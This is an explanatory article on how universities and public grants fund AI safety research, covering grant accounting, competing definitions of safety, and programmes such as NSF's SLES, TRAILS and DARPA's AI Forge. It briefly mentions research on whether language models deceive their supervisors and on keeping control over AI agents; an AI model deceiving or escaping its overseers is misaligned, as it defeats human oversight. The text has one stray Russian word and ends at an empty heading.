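# Academic Funding of AI Safety Research: What Universities and Public Grants Contribute, and What Counts

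## How universities are funded, and what "AI safety" can mean

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause. AI companies and non-profit organisations do some of it, and universities do the rest with money from governments, private donors and their own budgets. Estimates of what universities and public agencies contribute differ enormously. One put the academic contribution for 2023 at about $1 million, excluding a dedicated US government programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated that the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) directorate for computer and information science and engineering (CISE) gave 10–15% of its AI grant money in 2018–2022 to "trustworthy AI". NSF as a whole was putting nearly $800 million a year into AI research, so even a tenth of CISE's portion was probably tens of millions of dollars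 a year.

Both figures could be right. The $1 million covers only research on the dangers of advanced AI that private safety donors had not already funded. The analysts at the Federation of American Scientists counted grants on reliability, explanation, fairness and privacy for any kind of AI system.

### How money reaches a university researcher

A professor who wants to hire doctoral students and buy computing time usually applies for a competitive grant. Outside experts review her proposal, and the funding agency pays for a named project over a fixed period. A studentship, more often called a fellowship in the United States, covers one doctoral student's living costs and often the fees. Core funding is money that a university can spend as it chooses, mainly from tuition fees, general government support and endowment income. It pays for most permanent academic salaries. Donors also make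 gifts, and companies give grants or buy research under contract. Universities also make in-kind contributions by supplying staff time, studentships, buildings and computing without a project grant.

The fullest US record of this funding is a yearly survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), NSF's statistics office. According to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, which for most of them ran from July 2023 to June 2024. They spent $3.956 billion of it on computer and information sciences. The federal government paid $2.597 billion of that computing total, about two thirds, and universities put in $857 million of their own. Businesses supplied $188 million and non-profit organisations $110 million. State and local governments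 contributed roughly $100 million, as did all other sources combined.

None of this can be narrowed to AI safety. NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, which universities fill in, lists artificial intelligence as an example of a discipline within computer and information sciences and has no finer breakdown. Anyone who wants a safety total has to build it from individual grants, papers or people. Analysts often start with NSF, which publishes a searchable abstract of each award. But the Department of Defense financed more university computing research in 2024, $1,151 million against NSF's $910 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

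Under NCSES rules, universities report private money in several categories. A grant from a charitable foundation, including a company's foundation, goes under non-profit organisations. A gift that the donor has designated for research goes under "all other sources", and an unrestricted gift goes under the university's own funds. So "academic funding" has at least two meanings: money that universities and public agencies provide, and money that universities spend, whoever provided it. If a private foundation pays for all of a professor's safety research, her budget counts only under the second meaning.

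In-kind contributions are even harder to measure, because the official figures include only some of them. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* reports that universities contributed $30.2 billion across all fields in 2024. Of this, $21.3 billion was for research they financed themselves, $1.85 billion was cost sharing, which is what a university promises to add to an outside sponsor's grant, and $7.07 billion was unrecovered indirect costs. The Association of American Universities (AAU) describes indirect costs as the expenses of the infrastructure behind research, such as maintaining laboratories, fast data processing, and complying with safety rules. Outside sponsors reimburse part of these costs and the university pays the rest.

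NCSES tells universities to leave new research buildings and renovations out of their spending figures, along with estimates of the time staff spend on research while teaching budgets pay their salaries. The второй exclusion matters because this field depends largely on people's time. A commenter on NSF grant policy complained that the agency pays at most two months of a professor's salary, with an exception that programme managers rarely make easy to use, and so in effect expects universities to cover the rest of the research time. The spending figures also omit the work of a philosopher or computer scientist who thinks about AI risk between lectures, with no grant or research account. The $857 million of their own money that universities report spending on computing is therefore a lower bound on their contribution.

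### Award, commitment and yearly spending

Even when a grant is on record, its size can be reported as three different amounts. The award is the total a funder grants a project over its life. The commitment, which US agencies call an obligation, is the amount the funder has bound itself to pay so far. Yearly spending is the amount the university spends from the grant in a year.

The gap between these sums depends on the type of grant. NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants* describes two types. With a standard grant, NSF agrees to a fixed level of support for a fixed period and normally commits the whole sum at the start. With a continuing grant, it agrees to support an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to continue if money is available and the results are good enough. The federal grant database *Research Spending & Results* therefore has one field for "funds obligated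 to date" and another for the "estimated total award amount", which is the first year's money plus the instalments the agency expects to add. Copying the wrong field for a recent continuing grant can give a figure several times too high or too low.

*Chapter VI* of NSF's grant manual, which covers awards, allows a university to spend the money at any time in the award period and to extend that period once by up to twelve months if the work needs it. Projects tend to start slowly because the professor has to find students first.

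Suppose NSF awards a university $1 million over five years. That length is realistic because NSF, in its 2026 calls, encourages researchers to request up to five years of funding where the science justifies it. The sums below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Award announced | Committed, standard grant | Committed, continuing grant | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
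| 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 250 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every column totals $1 million. But someone who treats the announced amount as the first year's spending will report $1 million when the university spent only $100,000 that year. Someone who counts every active grant at full value each year, and then adds up the years, will report $5 million for a $1 million project.

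In a long-running programme, new awards are a fair guide to spending. If the agency makes one such grant every year, then from the fifth year on it announces $1 million a year and its universities spend $1 million a year, although the face value of the active grants is still $5 million. In the programme's first year, however, announcements are ten times spending. Public programmes for AI safety are recent and small, so the mismatch is likely to be worst in their records.

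A change in accounting practice can also make an old programme's funding appear to grow sharply when it hasn't. Grant Witness (2026), a project that analyses US federal grant data, compared commitments with payments for NSF's graduate fellowships. Between 2024 and 2025, new commitments rose 69%, from $228 million to $387 million, but payments to universities rose only from $216 million to $229 million, and the number of new fellows fell from 2,036 to 1,500. Commitments rose because NSF had begun to commit all three years of funding for each fellowship at once instead of one year at a time, which raised the commitment per new fellow from about $112,000 to $258,000.

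Yearly totals also may not show when the money was first promised. NSF's annual "award obligation amount" combines new awards with instalments and supplements on older grants. The number of grants is a poor measure of any of these amounts. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reported that by early September 2026 NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years, although Republicans on the House Science Committee had said in June that its total funding was "very commensurate" with previous years.

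### What counts as AI safety

Even with good accounting, the total depends on which grants count as AI safety. A conservative count includes only work explicitly aimed at advanced-AI risk, meaning severe harm from highly capable systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. An inclusive count adds work on robustness, interpretability, fairness or privacy, whatever its motive. Robustness is the ability of a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) to keep working on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs. Fairness research aims to remove harmful bias from a model's decisions, and privacy research aims to train models without exposing personal data. Much of this work addresses harms from systems already in use, though some of it may also help with later systems.

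The US government groups most of these aims under the term "trustworthy AI". The Federation of American Scientists relied mainly on the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which covers AI that is safe, reliable, secure, explainable, fair, accountable and protective of privacy. To sort grants, its analysts reduced the list to robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy, and warned that none of the four is sharply defined. Accountability has no category of its own, so the analysts were already using a narrower definition than NIST's when they counted the funding.

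The philosophers Jacqueline Harding (Stanford) and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (Rutgers) have argued most directly for a broad definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which research counts as AI safety if and only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't matter, so research on biased algorithms qualifies alongside research on AI-assisted terrorism.

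They say that two tendencies in the field conflict with this definition. Many researchers and organisations describe AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalises work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in a built system, estimates how likely each is and recommends ways to reduce the overall risk. That approach includes testing a model on unusual inputs. It excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and proposals to license models by the computing power used in training, because neither uses an engineer's methods.

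Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for preferring the wide definition. First, it explains why such different projects form one field. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text developers trained them on, so separating "social" from "catastrophic" harm divides a single technical problem. Second, they expect the wide definition to lead to less harm, because funders would have to compare projects on their merits instead of automatically preferring one kind. One objection is that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. They reply that work on these risks would still come first if it does the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it does not.

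That reply is reasonable as an argument about how a field should set its priorities, but it helps less with measurement. Someone who wants to know how much public money goes into preventing loss of control needs that subtotal, whatever the whole field should be called. A conservative count can provide it without implying that fairness research is worth less.

The Safety Conception also depends on researchers' motives, which are hard to observe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Grant analysts usually have only the title and abstract, as the Federation of American Scientists did, so they can judge only the stated aim. If researchers learn that a funder likes the word "safety", the number of projects with a stated safety aim can rise without any change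 in the research. Sorting by content avoids this problem, but it also includes work meant only to make a product more accurate.

The amount of research counted as AI safety also depends on which disciplines are included. A technical count covers only computer science and related engineering, while a wider one includes lawyers who draft liability rules and social scientists who study how officials use AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the Safety Conception, includes governance research when its purpose is to reduce harm. It leaves out much work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on explanations that people may be owed whether or not they prevent harm. Some grants on transparency would therefore count as trustworthy AI but not as AI safety under this definition.

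Three hypothetical grants show the effect of these choices. The first funds research to help an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, still recognise road signs that are obscured by fog or have tape on them. The second funds work to stop a bank's lending model from refusing creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. The third funds tests of whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will deceive the people supervising it, and the grant's abstract mentions loss of control over future systems.

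| Rule for counting | Road signs | Lending | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative count | No | No | Yes |
| Inclusive count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four trustworthy-AI categories | Yes, as robustness | Yes, as fairness | Probably, as robustness or interpretability |
| Safety Conception | Yes, if the aim is to prevent accidents | Yes | Yes |
| Safety engineering only | Yes | Only with engineering methods | Only with engineering methods |

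Small changes to a project can move its grant from one cell to another. If the road-sign researchers add a paragraph saying that their method should carry over to far more capable systems, a lenient conservative count might include their grant, even though the experiments are the same. If the lending project moves to a law school and studies whether banks owe rejected applicants an explanation, it falls outside a technical count and may fall outside the Safety Conception too. Some estimators avoid the yes-or-no decision by applying a relevance discount, which counts adjacent research at a fraction of the value of research aimed directly at advanced-AI risk. The result then depends heavily on the fraction, which nobody has measured.

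Suppose the three grants are five-year awards of $600,000 for the road signs, $300,000 for lending and $100,000 for deception, and the universities spend the money evenly over the five years. The inclusive count covers all three grants and comes to $1 million, while the conservative count covers only the deception grant and comes to $100,000. If one author publishes total awards using the inclusive count and another publishes yearly spending using the conservative count, their figures will be $1 million and $20,000. These differ fiftyfold, even though both are calculated correctly from the same three records.

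## Public grant programmes that name AI safety

Looking at government programmes set up for AI safety by name avoids arguments over which grants to count, because the funder has defined the scope and usually published a budget. The United States has few such programmes. NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) in 2023 and has since closed it. The Pentagon's research agency launched AI Forge, which has a military purpose, in 2026. Far more federal money goes to general AI research, where safety may be one of many topics.

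### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES) call for proposals (2023) set out a plan to spend $20 million, half in the 2023 fiscal year and half in 2024. NSF ran the programme with two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety that mainly distributes money from Good Ventures, a foundation. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a component that learns from data, so the term covers both chatbots and cars that use machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

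NSF described the dangers in terms that fit both present and future systems. It wanted researchers to prevent both obvious blunders, such as crashes, and silent failures, in which a system reports unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data or competently achieves an objective nobody intended. That last failure is close to a central worry about advanced AI, that a very capable system will pursue the wrong goal effectively. But NSF listed ordinary uses, such as medicine, criminal justice, vehicles and finance.

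NSF required each team of applicants to state in plain English what "safe" meant for its whole system and to list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe. The team also had to supply a technique for establishing how far the safety property held, and check that technique by simulation, prototypes and work with real systems. Promising a better score on a standard test was not enough. NSF reasoned that a fixed set of test examples gives little assurance about conditions the system has never met, and that checking every possible input may be impossible. For a delivery robot, the safety property might be that it never touches a pedestrian, assuming nobody approaches faster than a running adult. The team would need a method for estimating how often the robot breaks this rule, and trials to find out whether the estimates are right.

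NSF refused to consider projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate on standard tasks. Without that exclusion, much ordinary product improvement could pass as safety research. The rule still allows work that might speed up AI development. For example, a project to find out how a language model stores facts could qualify, even if companies used the findings mainly to build stronger models.

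SLES also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although deliberately misleading inputs are a standard subject of robustness research. It was therefore narrower than "trustworthy AI". NSF might have accepted the work on fog in the hypothetical road-sign project described earlier, but rejected the work on tape if the tape represented sabotage.

A Foundation project could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and a Synergy project between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four. NSF planned to award up to five Foundation grants and four Synergy grants for each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. Nine grants at the maximum would cost $10 million, the whole budget for one year. US universities and colleges could apply, as could non-profit research bodies such as independent laboratories and observatories. Companies and foreign universities were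 ineligible, and employees of the two private partners could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

NSF also prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so the SLES budgets do not include any staff time or computing that universities supplied beyond the grants.

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned $20 million. The public contribution was about $15 million, if NSF spent what it planned. Open Philanthropy recorded the gift under its work on potential risks from advanced AI, while NSF counted the same money as funding for research on learning systems of every kind. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants to NSF's $20 million would count the $5 million twice.

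NSF went slightly over its plan in the first round, announcing $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that researchers at a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory had a part in one grant of each size.

At least five of the 11 projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous equipment. Princeton researchers proposed software to monitor a self-driving car or home robot continuously and intervene when it was about to do something unsafe. A University of Virginia team planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which driving software fails, and then correct the software. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley proposed stress tests for electricity systems that use machine learning. Other grants paid for more general methods.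 Wisconsin researchers aimed to detect data unlike anything in a model's training. Researchers at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State sought safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Two of the projects dealt with systems that generate text or other sequences. Harvard's project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, was to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates, and NSF expected the results to help prevent discrimination and align AI with human values. Under a conservative definition of AI safety, the Harvard project would probably count and the other might. Two grants of average size come to about $2 million of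 the $10.9 million.

One argument for counting more of them is that if researchers learn to prove that a robot will stay within limits, the same mathematics might later constrain a much more capable system. Such proofs, however, depend on assumptions about the environment. Engineers can describe an electricity network fairly precisely, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a general-purpose chatbot might encounter. How much of SLES is relevant to advanced AI depends on whether researchers can close that gap.

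Less public information is available about the second round. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes an SLES project that was not among the first 11, so NSF probably funded it after the January 2024 deadline. Another NSF award, for up to $400,000, is credited to the partnership with Open Philanthropy and apparently runs until July 2027. Its researchers are testing safety methods on small-scale autonomous racing cars. The second round therefore probably went ahead, but these awards don't show whether it reached the planned $10 million.

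NSF did not renew *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* under that name. The programme's page is marked "Archived" and lists no later call, but researchers are still spending the money. If the first grants began at the end of 2023 and the last four-year grants end in 2028, the $20 million is spread over about five years. That is roughly $4 million a year, $3 million of it public, compared with the $10 million a year that NSF announced.

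### The AI institutes

NSF also funds the National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes, a network of university consortia with large multi-year grants. In 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven of them, with other federal agencies and outside partners, and gave "ethical and trustworthy AI" as one of the aims. Most of this money does not belong in even an inclusive count of safety funding, because the institutes study many applications of AI and trustworthiness is a condition on the work rather than its subject. Including sums like this can make public funding for safety look very large.

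One of the seven, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), does have trustworthiness as its subject. The University of Maryland leads the institute, which has a $20 million award from NSF and NIST. In August 2026, TRAILS made its fourth round of seed grants, giving five teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each, just over $515,000 in total (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*).

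One team will study why people react differently to the same AI failure, using a public database of incidents and comparing kinds of explanation that might restore trust. Another will design a certificate course in responsible AI for public health workers. The round also includes work on safer drones and on helping local governments with AI policy. Nearly all of this concerns present harms. The seed grants are also meant to help teams compete for larger outside awards, so the institute could influence the field more than its budget suggests. The grants appear to be part of the $20 million, so adding them to that total would count them twice.

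The next round of institutes focused less on safety. According to R&D World's *NSF invests $100M in AI research institutes*, NSF committed $100 million in 2025, with Capital One and Intel, to five institutes and a community hub. Cornell's institute uses AI to find new materials, and Illinois's uses it to find and make molecules. Colorado's builds AI partners for groups of schoolchildren. The University of Texas institute studies the foundations of machine learning and plans to work on methods for handling noisy data and making models more reliable, especially in health care. Brown University's institute works on AI assistants for mental health, and safety is part of the problem it studies.

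A broad count might include the Brown institute and some of the Texas work, but it should not include the $100 million, which is not all public money.

### NSF's calls in late 2026

In August 2026 NSF published 12 new calls for proposals, worth more than $1.5 billion in total, in fields from astronomy to civil engineering. None of the titles or short summaries in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) mentions AI safety. Only one call, Expeditions in Computing, comes from CISE, the computing directorate that ran SLES. It is for ambitious research that could shape the future of computing. A team could presumably propose a safety project there, but it would compete with proposals from every other part of computer science.

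AI is prominent in these plans, mainly as a research tool. NSF said it would favour projects that use AI, advanced computation and automation to do science that was previously impossible. The same is true of X-Labs, a ten-year, $1.5 billion initiative that pays independent teams to reach set milestones. In September NSF added three topics to it: AI for physical systems, biology "from sequence to function", and the physical limits of computation. ExecutiveGov reported a further $100 million in August for regional centres that give researchers and students access to AI computing.

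In October NSF announced more programmes, including plans to use "super intelligence" to speed up discovery. By then its website had renamed a focus area from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". Analysts who search grant records by keyword will have to allow for the new term. Otherwise they could mistake the change of label for a fall in AI funding, or mistake a chemistry project with "super intelligence" in its title for work on advanced AI.

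The $1.5 billion is also not guaranteed. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the calls depend on the money Congress provides each year (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

### Cancelled grants

In April 2025, NSF also said it was ending awards that no longer matched its priorities, such as those on diversity, equity and inclusion or misinformation. FedScoop describes NSF grants as a flashpoint of the second Trump administration, with efforts to bar diversity-related grants and cancel funds already awarded. In August 2026, the Justice Department told NSF that three of its science education programmes were unconstitutional because they took race and ethnicity into account.

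These policies threaten some parts of AI safety more than others. A fairness project like the hypothetical lending grant, or a project on how chatbots spread false claims about elections, clearly resembles the grants that officials wanted to end, while a project on proving that a robot stays within its limits does not. The cancellations have therefore probably reduced inclusive counts more than conservative ones, although nobody has published a reliable figure for the loss to AI safety specifically. Even projects with no politically sensitive content face the wider fall in new NSF grants that Zhang reported.

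Cancellation also means that a university can receive less than it was awarded. Suppose NSF awards a fairness project $600,000 over three years and cancels the grant after the first, when the university has spent $200,000. The press release will still show $600,000. A record of commitments may show either figure, depending on whether the agency has updated it. Researchers who worry about losing funding may also replace "fairness" in their abstracts with "reliability across user groups", which would make fairness research seem to shrink by more than it has.

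### AI Forge and other defence research

The largest new federal effort that names parts of AI safety is AI Forge, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research with military uses. DARPA (2026) traces AI Forge to *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House document of July 2025. The plan called for a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and adversarial robustness, which is the ability to withstand deliberate attack. DARPA was to lead it with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit within NIST. CAISI's staff budget is separate from the grants and should not count as academic funding.

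DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies. The results went into a report on "critical AI challenges", and DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses, which suggests interest, though responding took the universities little effort.

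The three themes sound like safety research, but the stated purposes are mixed. DARPA wants AI that operators can understand and that behaves predictably when the stakes are high. It also expects the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. NSF's assistant director for technology said AI Forge would advance AI capabilities for national security. Some AI safety researchers use "control" for methods that would keep a model from doing serious harm even if it were trying to, but Marge (2026), the programme's manager, summed up the control theme as "ensuring reliable performance" in a letter to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

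The second set of challenges is closer to concerns about advanced AI. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the contractor's platform for the programme, lists nine, under the three original themes and a fourth called AI assurance. They include controlling AI systems that conduct research and experiments on their own, verifying scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise, and finding ways to keep authority over AI agents as their objectives change and their capabilities grow. A conservative count could reasonably include projects on these topics. A project to keep a military system working under attack would be harder to justify including, since the same research could make a weapon more dependable.

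DARPA told universities to expect several awards a year, each worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to one year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads, with new calls expected about every six months. Computing costs were outside the main budget, so a project's full cost may be higher. DARPA's descriptions of the programme don't give an overall budget. If it made six awards a year at the first-round cap, the total would be $9 million, close to what SLES announced for each of its two years.

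Only universities and the military academies can be lead institutions. Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition, and a governing council chooses the winners. Each university may submit one proposal per round. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of her time on the project, and she and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Foreign colleagues can take part with approval. DARPA wants the results released under permissive open-source licences, so other researchers should be able to use them.

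In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, although the first round of applications had closed. AI Forge had no published funding for any laboratory by then.

Other DARPA programmes fund related research. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and when it will fail. Its premise is that the usual tests resemble quizzes for people, and a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong after a simple rewording. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) invites research on protecting military AI, the kind of subject that NSF excluded from SLES. DARPA can fund such work through procurement contracts, which companies often win, so a programme's total funding would overstate what universities receive.

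### Programmes outside the United States

The largest British programme, Safeguarded AI, is several times the size of SLES. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which resembles DARPA but has no military mission, announced £59 million for it in 2024. The programme aimed to produce mathematical guarantees for AI that manages critical systems. Companies and non-profit organisations can also win ARIA funding, so universities receive only part of the £59 million.

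The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs its own researchers and also makes grants. In May 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it offered £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand risks from AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The money came from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so the total can't be counted as public spending. In 2023, UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a university consortium, mostly for work on the effects of present systems.

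In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, a charity that supports university scientists, and part through the government's National Research Council. Counting the whole C$50 million as university grants would therefore include money that pays government scientists.

### The US programmes compared

The table gives planned or announced sums. "Both" means that the stated aims cover advanced-AI risk and present harms.

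| Programme | Public sum | Private co-funding | Years | Yearly average | Open to universities | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | $15 million | $5 million from Open Philanthropy | 2023–24 | $10 million, of which $7.5 million public | All of it, in competition with non-profit research bodies | Both, with most first-round projects on systems already in use |
| TRAILS | $20 million | None stated | From 2023 | $4 million, if the award lasts five years | All of it | Present harms |
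| AI Forge | No total; up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Companies take part; no sum stated | From 2026 | Unknown | All project awards | Both, for national security |

SLES and TRAILS together average $11.5 million a year in public money while both are making awards. That is more than ten times the narrow estimate of $1 million for 2023, but well below the tens of millions a year implied by the Federation of American Scientists' broad estimate. Part of the gap is grants made outside any named programme.

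### Safety research under general calls

A recent Defense Department award shows how such grants go unnoticed. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a $7.5 million Rutgers-led project to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Current models learn patterns well but can produce unreliable results that are hard to explain, while systems built on explicit rules struggle with uncertainty. The researchers hope to keep the strengths of both and build AI that can explain how it reached a conclusion. The award averages $1.5 million a year over five years, and the University of Maryland's share is at most $1.4 million in total.

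The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a general competition for basic research, funds the project, so a search limited to programmes with "safety" in the title would miss it. An inclusive count could admit the project under interpretability or robustness, but a conservative one would leave it out because its declared uses are autonomous systems, emergency response and scientific discovery.

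In NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* also lists the explainability and robustness of AI-based decisions among the topics of NSF's foundational AI research, alongside computer vision and language technology. The topics share one heading, so readers cannot tell from the request how much NSF intends to spend on safety.

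## Adding up funders' grant records

Most published totals for AI safety funding come from grant databases. An analyst lists the funders she knows of, collects their grant records, picks out the AI safety grants and adds up the amounts. Picking them out is fairly easy when a funder specialises. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up to reduce risks to humanity's future, recommended $34.2 million in grants in 2025. Organisations that clearly work mainly on AI account for $28.2 million of that, and including every organisation that does some work on AI raises the sum only to $30.6 million.

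Mistakes in choosing which funders to count are harder to notice, because the total doesn't show who was left out. Analysts have mostly started with donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. These donors began funding work on risks from advanced AI early, and many publish their grants.

### Totals before 2023

Sebastian Farquhar compiled one of the first totals of AI safety spending in February 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He counted organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out mainstream computer science on related subjects such as verification because its relevance and budgets were too hard to assess. By this conservative count, spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. His 2017 figure of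 $9.09 million was a forecast he called "a very loose guess", though later writers have quoted it as an estimate of actual spending. The chart in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a repost of his article, shows $10.5 million for the same year, partly because it adds an assumed $1 million for an organisation that teaches rationality.

Farquhar listed academic research separately, with nothing in 2014 and 2015, $1.22 million in 2016 (19% of that year's total) and a forecast of $1.48 million for 2017. But this category covers only technical work. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the two organisations that did almost all the field's work in 2014, appears mainly under "AI strategy", so universities were already spending a large part of the money when the academic figure was zero.

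Farquhar noted that most funding for academic technical research came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, so universities and governments did not supply most of the $1.22 million either. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes about $7 million for 37 research teams, donated by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. FLI chose the teams in 2015, and Farquhar assumed that they spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

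Later estimates were larger but less precise about when the money was spent. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, used Open Philanthropy's grant records to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at $10–50 million. The apparent jump from $9 million to $40 million in two years comes from comparing a forecast of spending with a sum of grants, some of which ran for several years.

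### McAleese's academic estimate

In 2023 Stephen McAleese published *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which he updated in January 2025. He added up grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funds, and made separate estimates for companies, universities and small donors. He covered risks from advanced AI and did not try to measure work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or the labour market.

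For university research, he also required that effective-altruist funds not already be paying for it. A doctorate on AI safety would count if it were funded by a government studentship, but not if it were funded by an Open Philanthropy grant. He left out spending on teaching and campuses, though he acknowledged that some effective-altruist money also goes to training and infrastructure.

McAleese's simple model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low end includes only academics connected with effective altruism, and the high end also includes everyone else's contribution to AI safety. His best guess was $1 million a year, which he called conservative. Adding the $10 million that NSF planned for SLES brought the total for 2023 to $11 million.

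The top of that range is about 290 times the bottom, and his best guess is close to the bottom. The geometric mean of the two ends, $220,000 and $64 million, is about $3.75 million. He cites a case for going much higher, a headcount model by Gavin Leech in which academia contributes roughly as much as effective altruism even after a heavy discount for relevance. He stayed low because he was "pretty sure" that effective-altruist funds paid for most of the academic groups working on safety.

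One programme in McAleese's own overview suggests that his estimate of $1 million a year for academia worldwide is too low. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation announced £117 million, about $150 million, for centres that train doctoral students in AI. McAleese calculated that this should support at least 500 students. Spread over the four years of a British doctorate, the money comes to $37.5 million a year, and 2.7% of that is $1 million. With staggered intakes the money might last eight years, which would raise the share needed to about 5%. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of several priority areas, alongside subjects such as health and farming. The programme would match McAleese's worldwide estimate if a few dozen of its students worked on advanced-AI risk. He might still be right if hardly any of them do, but he gives no count of their topics.

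The $11 million for 2023 combines two definitions. The $1 million covers only advanced-AI risk, while the other $10 million covers all SLES grants. By the rough count given earlier, only about $2 million of the first $10.9 million in SLES grants was clearly connected with that risk, so a consistently conservative figure for 2023 would be nearer $3 million than $11 million. McAleese excludes effective-altruist money, so he should also subtract Open Philanthropy's contribution to SLES. If that was a quarter of each year's budget, the total falls to $8.5 million even if all other SLES money is counted.

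### Who pays for the academic groups

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley fits McAleese's claim about private funding well. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave it $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year. That annual amount from a single private grant is more than twice his estimate for all other academic funding.

The evidence for two other groups on his list is thinner. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for alignment research in November 2022, which might pay for one or two junior researchers for a year, but not for a laboratory. In 2022, SFF gave the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague $425,000, which could be a large part of a small group's budget. FHI also had private support. It planned to put £1 million of one Open Philanthropy grant into its reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and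 to spend the rest on junior staff.

These records show that private donors supported the groups, but not how much governments and universities paid the same people, and McAleese gives no full budget for any of the groups. Berkeley presumably pays Steinhardt's salary as a professor, so some of his research time is an in-kind contribution that doesn't appear in any funder's database.

The list of groups is also somewhat circular, because people who follow effective-altruist funding are most likely to know the academics whom effective altruists fund. The first SLES grants went largely to institutions not on the list. The list includes Berkeley, Cambridge, New York University, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, but Berkeley was the only listed university among the recipients that NSF announced. Its two projects dealt with electricity systems and with machines that learn in unfamiliar surroundings. McAleese's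 reason is convincing for centres founded to study advanced-AI risk, but much weaker for researchers elsewhere who study it with ordinary departmental money.

### The 2024 table

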